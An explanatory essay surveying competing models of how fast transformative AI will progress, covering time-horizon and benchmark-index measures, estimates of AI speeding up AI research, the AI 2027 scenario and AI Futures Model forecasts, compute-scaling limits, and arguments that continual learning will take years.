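# How Quickly Transformative AI Will Mature: Competing Models of the Pace of Progress

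## What a time model of AI progress is

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy defined it in roughly those terms in 2016. Forecasters have long argued about when such systems will arrive, and most of the public argument is about that date. But a date doesn't specify what happens then, or how fast AI progresses before and after.

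A time model of AI progress describes how AI capability, or its effects, unfold over time, including the shape and speed of the change as well as the dates of milestones. A timeline is narrower and forecasts only when AI will reach a stated milestone. Two people can share a timeline but hold different time models, in which case they should respond differently to the same news. Suppose both expect some milestone in 2032. If one of them expects steady progress until then, a new system that fits the trend is no reason to revise that view. The other may expect slow progress until AI takes over AI research and fast progress afterwards, and so has to watch for signs of that takeover.

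The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, shows how much a predicted date can depend on the assumed shape of progress. With this version, the group moved its predicted date for the full automation of coding three to five years later. Much of the shift came from the group becoming less optimistic about how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all of the coding. In November 2026, the group moved its dates earlier because of new evidence about that speedup, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explained in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

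The AI Futures Model also covers takeoff, the period between AI that speeds up AI research and AI far beyond human ability. Takeoff may be fast or slow. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and so speed up further progress, could make it fast. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also describes paths of progress, grouping five scenarios into three trajectories according to whether the advance of AI capabilities has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

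### Capability, deployment and change in society

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, divides the path from laboratory to society into three stages. The first, capability existence, is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second, operational deployment, is when people have built that ability into widely used products or workflows. The third, the onset of societal transformation, is when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a large scale.

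The gaps between the stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first manufacturers adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against applying that lag directly to AI, because companies can distribute software almost instantly through the cloud. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Both figures count users, so they belong to the deployment stage. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use together with the changes in work and organisation that it requires, and user counts are weak evidence of those changes.

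Many disagreements about AI dates are about different stages of progress. Computer scientists usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast economic change. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Dates from expert surveys similarly differ by decades depending on how the question is worded.

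Even within the capability stage, people forecast dates for different events. Lifland and colleagues forecast two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A SAR could be superb at AI research and unremarkable elsewhere, so the arrival of TED-AI in 2027 would be a much bigger change than the arrival of a SAR that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds other events that people mean when they talk about timelines, including the first impact on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

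Distinguishing the stages does not resolve the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### The three views

On the short-window view, the decisive gains will fall within a few years or less, mainly because AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own improvement.

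On the multi-year view, today's systems are capable but flawed, and they will need many more years of research, data and engineering before they can do most work. People who hold this view disagree about whether the missing pieces are refinements of current methods or something more radical.

On the gradual view, AI will transform society over decades. Adoption and institutional change set the pace, however quickly the laboratories move.

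These correspond loosely to three archetypes in the RAND study, called scaling maximalists, paradigm shift advocates and economic skeptics. The short-window and multi-year views conflict over when the capability will exist, while the gradual view concerns a different stage. Someone who holds the gradual view can therefore agree with either of the others about when the capability will exist, and can consistently expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and a recognisable labour market in 2040.

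The fast position also consists of separate claims, and *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) identifies three: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that such systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. Someone can accept the first and doubt the second, or accept both and doubt the third. Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, thinks their best arguments count against the speed and scale of each claim but not its direction.

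### Measures of pace

The best-known measure of capability over time is the time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, such as 50 or 80 percent, where length means the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in a paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The team assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering and machine learning, and had skilled people attempt most of them against the clock. It then ran AI systems on the tasks and fitted a curve for each system:

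probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do a task, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. For o3, an OpenAI model of early 2025, h was about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best systems had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter but had grown at about the same rate.

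A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the system works alone. The system usually finishes much sooner. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might be faster. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, with clear goals that a computer can check. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google, that horizons on real work inside those companies are many times shorter.

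A second measure pools many tests. Individual benchmarks wear out: within months or a few years the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

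score of m on b = σ(α × (C − D))

A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer can find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets the published index at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capability. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the index.

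A single score leaves out some of a model's strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall score implied on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, where Gemini models were stronger. But the index helps show what "acceleration" means. On the paper's original scale, the best models' scores rose in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues also found that the score tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely. By their formula, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on the index and an exponential curve on a chart of time horizons. If the line on the index became twice as steep, the doubling time would halve.

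The remaining two measures concern AI's effect on AI research, and people often confuse them. Labour uplift is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Progress acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than before.

Labour uplift can mean several things, which *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes. Under the strictest definition, a company has an uplift of 4 if it would be as happy to keep AI as to give it up and have its staff do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Having four times as many staff would be worth much less. Asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI gives another answer, since people use AI for low-value jobs that they would otherwise have skipped. Self-reports also add error. In a METR (2026) survey,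 engineers and researchers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any subgroup, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated their gains.

Progress acceleration is usually much smaller than labour uplift, because researchers also need experimental compute, and working faster does not give them more of it. Experimental compute is the computing power used to test research ideas, rather than to train the final model. Redwood Research roughly estimates that research progress rises with labour uplift to the power 0.55 and with experimental compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a labour uplift of 4 makes research 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. About two thirds of AI progress comes from this kind of research and the rest from larger training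 runs, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and those values would make overall progress anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

Kwa (2026), writing for himself, not METR, reasoned similarly from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding was half of a researcher's job, eight times the code means a labour uplift of about 2.8 (the square root of 8). With Redwood's exponents, that uplift makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

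A claim of acceleration also needs a baseline and a cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy counts acceleration as "dramatic" when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and there is a plausible case that AI automation, not extra computing power, is responsible. Lifland and colleagues derive an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Redwood's weights, that would require a labour uplift of about 3.7, so Lifland and colleagues consider it much more significant than staff being 1.7 times as productive.

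### A worked comparison

This example is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts with a system that has a 50 percent time horizon of 16 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks no longer gave reliable measurements above that length. The target is a 2,000-hour task, about one person's working year. It has to be a single connected project, because 2,000 separate one-hour jobs would count as a one-hour task repeated. The target is 125 times as long as the starting horizon, or about seven doublings away.

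Seven doublings take about 49 months at the 2025 paper's long-run trend of one every seven months, and about 28 months at one every four. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Williams uses current measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) to put the pace since 2024 at one doubling every three to four months. If progress speeds up further progress, so that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the seven doublings take about 21 months (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on).

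The last two paths would be hard to tell apart for the first year. After 12 months the horizon is 128 hours with steady four-month doublings and about 167 hours with shrinking ones, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. By month 36 the steady path has had nine doublings and the shrinking path almost 22. The shrinking doubling times never add up to more than 40 months, however many there are, so taken literally they imply an infinite horizon at a fixed date. The pattern must break before then, and how far to trust such a curve depends on the reasons for thinking that the shrinkage will last.

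Adoption follows a different sort of curve. Suppose that the share of firms using the system in earnest follows an S-curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again near the top:

share of firms = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (years since the halfway point)))

At a growth rate of 0.3 a year, adoption takes 2 × ln 3 / 0.3, or about 7.3 years, to rise from 25 to 75 percent of firms, regardless of the capability curve. A simple way to combine adoption with capability is to assume that a quarter of firms have adopted the system on the day it reaches the target.

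| Path of the time horizon | Months to the 2,000-hour task | Months to 75 percent of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 49 | 137 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 28 | 116 |
| First doubling 4 months, each later one 10 percent shorter | 21 | 109 |

On the slowest path, the capability takes more than twice as long to arrive as on the fastest, but reaching use by three quarters of firms takes only about a quarter longer. The first column of months matters most for what a laboratory could do with such a system, and the second for the effects on employment.

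The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the adoption rate stays at 0.3 however good the systems become. People who hold the short-window view have reason to reject this assumption, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment. At a rate of 0.6, the climb from 25 to 75 percent takes 44 months instead of 88, which brings the later date forward by more than the 28 months between the fastest and slowest capability paths.

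## The short-window view: AI research automated within a few years

Most industries must wait for AI to become reliable and affordable, then reorganise their work around it. AI companies can skip much of that wait because they already have the systems, their staff know how to use them, and they benefit immediately from faster research. On the short-window view, AI could therefore transform AI research while most other work carries on much as before, and the resulting systems could then transform everything else.

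### From coding to every other field

The argument starts with coding, where a company can train AI by rewarding programs that pass their tests. The AI Futures Project calls an AI an Automated Coder (AC) if a company that had it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

But coding is only part of research, which also involves deciding which ideas to test, designing experiments and interpreting the results. AI researchers call the judgement this takes "research taste". It matters because compute for experiments would be limited even with unlimited programmers, and a company with better taste learns more from each experiment. The AI Futures Project estimates that unlimited coding labour would speed up research by a factor of 2 to about 200 (90 percent interval).

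Once AI also matches the taste of the best human researchers, the company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and can run many copies of it around the clock. People who hold the short-window view expect the resulting recursive self-improvement to compress years of progress into months.

The last step is from AI research to everything else. A company can set a SAR to work on whatever its AI systems do badly, such as law or biology, so Mowshowitz expects a company with a SAR to reach Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) quickly. Sceptics dispute this step most. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people with long timelines usually think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, and that collecting it will take time however good the researchers are.

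### *AI 2027*: the argument as a story

The best-known version of this argument is a scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). It describes the years after its publication period by period, with figures for computing power, AI capabilities and the speed of research. It draws on trends, war games, comments from experts and experience of working at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, during 2027.

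Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained its purpose on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). He said that many people had claimed some kind of AI takeover could happen, but few had worked through what it would look like. The authors wrote the first period, asked what would follow from it, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started again. The published version has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". They added the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

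Writing the argument as a story forces the authors to say how each stage leads to the next, so a critic can point to the month in which the story stops being plausible. It also lets them compare the story with real events. Kokotajlo uses this comparison to forecast. If events move at three quarters of the story's speed, he stretches the remaining dates to match. In August 2026, he and his colleagues put the real pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's, but by November they thought AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had depicted for five months later.

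The story in AI 2027 is much less likely than the general claim that AI will soon automate AI research, because each specific event it describes could turn out wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented it as one of many possible futures. They also had to correct a common misreading of the title. When they published, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were later. When a forecast has a long tail, someone can give 2027 a higher probability than any other single year and still think the milestone will more likely than not come after it.

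### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model replaces the story with a simulation. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A company can raise it by buying more chips or by finding better algorithms. The simulation repeats a loop:

1. Human engineers and AI agents together supply coding labour.
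2. Coding labour and experimental compute determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. Research taste determines how much progress the company gets from them.
4. That progress makes the software more efficient, although each further gain takes more research than the one before.
5. More efficient software and larger training runs raise effective compute. The next AI systems can then do more of the coding and have better taste.

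The simulation takes the growth of computing power and of the human workforce as inputs. The milestones are levels of capability that the simulation reaches as effective compute rises. AC comes when AI can do the full range of coding tasks, and SAR when it has both the coding ability and the taste to replace the best human researchers. The model measures the distance from SAR to TED-AI in units of the gap between a median human researcher and a top one. This assumes that expertise in other fields lies further along the same scale as expertise in AI research. Tadepalli objects to this assumption because, in the model, any evidence of faster AI research is then also evidence that AI will soon be better than experts at everything.

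The forecast for what happens after AC depends strongly on two estimates about research taste. The first is how much more a top researcher gets out of the same experiments than a median one. Lifland's central estimate in August 2026 was four times as much. The second is how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. Kokotajlo assumed faster improvement than Lifland did, and the forecast time from AC to superintelligence is very sensitive to this rate. Evidence on the rate is only starting to appear. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the model, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tests of research taste. Those tests used tasks with checkable answers, but much of a researcher's judgement concerns questions that nobody can check quickly.

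The date of AC depends on how much effective compute it requires, which nobody can measure directly. In the first version of the model, the forecaster chose the time horizon that an AC would need and extrapolated the trend until AI reached it. It's hard to say what that horizon should be, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, cut his requirement from three years to one year at 80 percent success. If horizons double every four months, his new estimate at the time, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

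By August 2026 the group preferred to use coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple form of the method assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

uplift after t months − 1 = (uplift now − 1) × 2^(t / doubling time)

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, an AC would arrive in about May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the wait falls to about 15 months.

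The shorter doubling time came from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, the answers imply a doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the survey followed the release of an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Staff probably overestimate their uplift. A steady bias would affect the estimated growth rate much less than the estimated level, but a growing bias would distort the growth rate more.

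The full model also uses a third method, which extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that might correspond to an AC. Each author weights the three methods, giving most weight to uplift. In August, Kokotajlo's three dates for AC were close together, which he took as some reason for more confidence. This is a weak reason, because he had chosen the inputs for all three himself. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that they might have been biased without noticing.

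The August version also added the time needed to train a new system before a company can benefit from better algorithms. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, because AI researchers can't run on an improvement as soon as they find it.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a much simpler model, with fewer parameters, as a rough check on the AI Futures Model and finds that its conclusions hold up fairly well. If growth continued at early 2026 rates, AI would do more than 99 percent of AI research and development by 2035, and research output would be 300 to 3,000 times higher. The date was most sensitive to how steeply the returns to software research diminish and how quickly automation spreads through tasks as effective compute grows. A short window therefore requires fairly favourable values for both, as well as the loop itself.

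### The forecast of 10 November 2026

In November 2026, new evidence suggested that the loop was already running faster than the group had assumed. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues based their estimate of a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI on this judgment. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that level by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the group's.

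They then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways.

| Method | What it projects forward | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, held constant | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of their uplift, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
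| Uplift per index point | The growing effect on research of each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures with an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The research taste method is the AI Futures Model without the feedback. It assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace and estimates when AI's research taste will be good enough for a SAR. The two dates differ in whether they allow for uncertainty in the parameters. Because recent progress has been faster than the historical rate, the method gives a date in 2027 even if automation never speeds up research any further.

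Labour uplift gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think this date could be too late, because an exponential curve leaves out the extra speed that automation should bring, or too early, because staff may be exaggerating their uplift. The extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels also leaves out that extra speed. It uses the company's published graph of how much of its research work AI does with different degrees of human involvement.

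In the index method, Lifland and colleagues observe that a one-point gain in ECI now raises research uplift by a larger factor than it used to, and they extrapolate that increase in a straight line. If staff's reports of their past uplift are accurate, the projected date is December 2027. If there was no meaningful automation a year ago, all of the speedup has happened since then, so the trend is steeper and the projected date is July.

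For the filtered model, the most elaborate method, Lifland and colleagues ran the existing model many times with different values for its uncertain parameters and kept only the runs in which AI-driven acceleration was 1.7 in November 2026. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. The runs also include further speedups from automation, which is why half of them reach SAR by February 2027, only three months after the forecast. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because most of the runs selected by the November figure alone had faster growth than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

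A February median deserves caution. The filter keeps only the small share of runs that were very unlikely under the model, and such a large surprise may mean that the model's structure is wrong, as well as its parameter values. The authors looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The result also depends on an uncertain measurement. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration, the AI-driven part would be only about 1.2, which matches the authors' figure for May and would leave little to explain.

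Most of the dates fall in the second half of 2027, but the five forecasts aren't independent. The research taste method is a simplified form of the AI Futures Model, and the authors used the filtered runs to judge which settings for it were plausible. METR's assessment therefore influences both methods. Labour uplift and the December version of the index method both rely on what staff say about their own productivity. Anthropic's automation graph is more independent, but it describes the same company that METR assessed. If Anthropic's recent progress had a temporary cause, several of the dates would be too early.

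Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, came to think that growth in experimental compute was a likely driver of the acceleration. More chips for experiments would speed up research even if AI did no more of it. That would weaken the case for a feedback loop, because automated researchers can't add chips as easily as they can add copies of themselves.

Lifland and colleagues also considered a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion in AI progress. Overall, they all now forecast that SAR will likely arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. The extrapolations that leave out feedback are of little use for forecasting TED-AI. Only the fuller model is informative about what happens after SAR, and its results for that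 period depend heavily on the disputed link between AI research and other fields.

All of this assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. The group had clarified in August that it forecasts what would happen if AI companies went as fast as technically feasible. A reader who expects governments or companies to intervene should therefore assign lower probabilities to these developments in 2027 than the group does. The group wants an industry-wide pause, and if one happened, the absence of a SAR at the end of 2027 would not show that the forecast was wrong.

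Mowshowitz takes the same evidence seriously but is less confident. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He also notes that small differences in the rate of acceleration produce large differences in dates, which applies to every method in the table.

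### Inputs that cannot keep growing

Another argument for a short window does not require measuring how much AI is speeding up research. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that AI had improved because companies were rapidly increasing the computing power, money and people they put into it. They could not keep up that rate of increase for much longer, he argued, so either AI would become transformative by about 2030 or its progress would probably slow.

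Todd began by noting that the computing power used to train leading systems had been rising more than fourfold a year, while better algorithms were making each unit of it about three times as effective each year. Together, these increased effective compute about twelvefold annually. Companies used this compute to improve their systems in four ways: larger base models, training in step-by-step reasoning, more time to think about each question, and software that let a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Todd expected all four to keep working until 2028.

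He then looked at what would stop the growth, using figures from early 2025:

- **Money.** The largest technology companies could afford a training run costing about $10 billion. The next tenfold increase would require an investment of hundreds of billions, and the one after that, trillions.
- **Electricity.** At the chip sales of the time, AI chips would be using more than 4 percent of American electricity by 2028. Ten times as many would need more than 40 percent.
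- **Chips.** TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably make five times as many, but fifty times as many would be a huge challenge.
- **People.** OpenAI had grown from about 300 staff to 3,000 in roughly four years. Discoveries get harder to make, so steady progress takes a growing workforce, and the supply of talented researchers is limited.

Because of these limits, Todd expected growth in computing power to slow between about 2028 and 2032. Algorithms would then improve more slowly too, because researchers need computing power to test them. He calculated that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took two and a half years, could take more than 14 years after the slowdown. That figure fits a combined improvement in computing power and algorithms of 50 percent a year. If each improved by 50 percent a year, the leap would take about seven years.

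A simple calculation shows why this concentrates the chances before 2030. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in effective compute brings a 15 percent chance of AI that can take over AI research. While effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the chance is about 16 percent a year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each slow to growth of 50 percent a year, the annual chance falls below 6 percent. Over five years of fast growth, the total chance is about 58 percent. If AI still cannot take over AI research by then, the chance over the next five years of slow growth is only about 25 percent.

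Todd thought AI was about as likely to have transformative effects by around 2030 as to slow markedly, though he admitted that he might say anything from 30 to 80 percent depending on the day. His argument is therefore as much a reason to expect a long wait after 2030 as a breakthrough before it. If AI still cannot do research by itself by 2031, someone who accepts the argument should push the expected date well back.

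The argument has partly held up. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that all four sources of progress had kept working and that his projections for the end of 2026 had been too low. The financial limit also looks less tight. The AI Futures Project noted in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, although it expected growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. Companies that earn more can pay for larger training runs, which postpones the slowdown in AI progress. But larger budgets don't remove the other limits, because power stations, chip factories and experienced researchers are harder to find at short notice than money.

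Both arguments for a short window involve the shortage of researchers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also expect growth in training compute and human research labour to slow, and think progress would slow too if AI did not help with the research. On Todd's account, AI has to start replacing human researchers before companies run out of them. The November evidence, if it is right, suggests that this replacement has begun several years before that point.

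### Paul Christiano's predictions

Paul Christiano came to a similar conclusion in the same month. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on making AI systems do what people intend. He formerly ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had recently joined OpenAI's board at the time of the interview. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three "if we do not slow". By superintelligence he meant systems that are much better than humans at almost everything, and that humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

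He separately put the risk that AI takes over or disempowers humanity in the next year at closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. That figure allows for the possibility that companies will slow down. He thought the risk would be significantly higher than 10 percent if they took no precautions that delayed them much. As a rough check, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence and even odds of losing control of it would give a risk of about 17 percent.

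Christiano's reasoning is similar to the AI Futures Project's. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he says that companies are increasingly automating AI development, which could rapidly raise both the quality and the quantity of the labour behind it. He thinks it urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away, a range that shows how little he claims to know about the date. He gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within the year, so he thinks it probably won't.

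His view deserves some weight because his timelines were not always among the shortest. On the same podcast in 2023 (Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*), he gave 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. But he and the AI Futures Project were responding to much of the same news, so their agreement does not independently confirm the forecast.

Patel has moved in the same direction. He spent a year and a half arguing that AI systems lack basic abilities to learn and that this limits their usefulness at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that view of current systems, but he now expects recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence by 2030. His window is several years longer than Kokotajlo's, which leaves time for AI researchers to work on the abilities he thinks are missing.

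In late November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress. Kokotajlo saw a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20 percent, although his median date for full automation is 2040. Both thought that even 20 percent was high enough to require a serious plan.

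## The multi-year view: capable systems that take years to mature

People who hold the multi-year view can be impressed by current AI and still expect full automation to take until 2040 or later. They note that a good employee learns the job over months, gets routine work right almost every time, and copes with situations nobody prepared her for. An AI system can beat her at many individual tasks and still be a poor replacement. If closing that gap takes research that nobody has done yet, larger versions of current systems will keep scoring better on tests but remain unable to do most jobs.

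According to Sarma and colleagues, people who think deep learning (training large neural networks on data) needs a few targeted inventions expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, while those who think deep learning has reached fundamental limits expect AGI in the 2050s or later.

Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead OpenAI in its early years and later ran AI at Tesla, gave the view its best-known number, ten years. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), he objected to talk of a "year of agents" and said he expected a decade of agents instead. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. He compared an agent to an intern and said nobody would yet give it an intern's work because agents were not intelligent enough, used computers badly and did not remember what people told them. He thought these problems were difficult but solvable.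 He admitted that the ten-year figure was an intuition from about 15 years of watching AI predictions succeed or fail. Fortune (2025) reported that he called his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions.

One of those failures was Karpathy's own work at OpenAI on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent almost never stumbled on a success it could learn from, because the field did not yet have language models that understood what was on the page. Karpathy concluded that researchers had tried several times to build the complete agent too early, and he suspected that some parts were still missing.

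### Learning on the job

A few months earlier, the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), had argued in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that the most important ability models lack is continual learning, the ability to improve with practice. He had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his own business to tidy transcripts, pick out clips to post and help write essays. Although these were all short, text-based tasks, he rated the results five out of ten. A new human assistant might have started lower but would have improved, while the models did not.

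Patel's example was the saxophone. A child learns to play it by blowing, listening and adjusting. Suppose a teacher instead sent each student away after the first mistake, wrote down what went wrong, and gave the notes to the next student, who had to play well at the first attempt. No set of notes would be good enough. Yet users teach a language model in much the same way, by rewriting its instructions.

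Models do learn within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions were better, but this improvement didn't last beyond the session. Some tools carry forward a written summary, which loses detail. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes undid an improvement that he and the model had worked out because the summary left out the reason for it.

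The difference comes from where a model stores information. Training compresses a huge amount of text into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Karpathy compared the result to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Text from the current session is more like working memory. Using figures for Meta's Llama 3 in the same interview, Patel estimated that the model stores about 35 million times as much information per word fragment from the session as from training. To learn a job, a model would have to move what matters from the session into lasting memory.

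An obvious solution is to keep training the weights while the system works. But in a September 2026 discussion with Patel, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said that after hundreds of small updates a model starts to lose general abilities it learned earlier, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"). This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, changes the weights less, so it preserves more of these abilities but adds little new knowledge. The participants expected companies to release updated models more and more often, and would consider the problem solved once updates came every hour.

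Other researchers think it will be easier. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company to build agents that learn continually. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". On his blog Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, replied to Patel that scaling up current systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning on the job. The news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* also places Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the optimists, but puts OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever on Patel's side.

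In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. For example, after six months an AI video editor would know his channel and audience as well as a human editor would. He thought that if progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, no matter how much data companies collected about the work.

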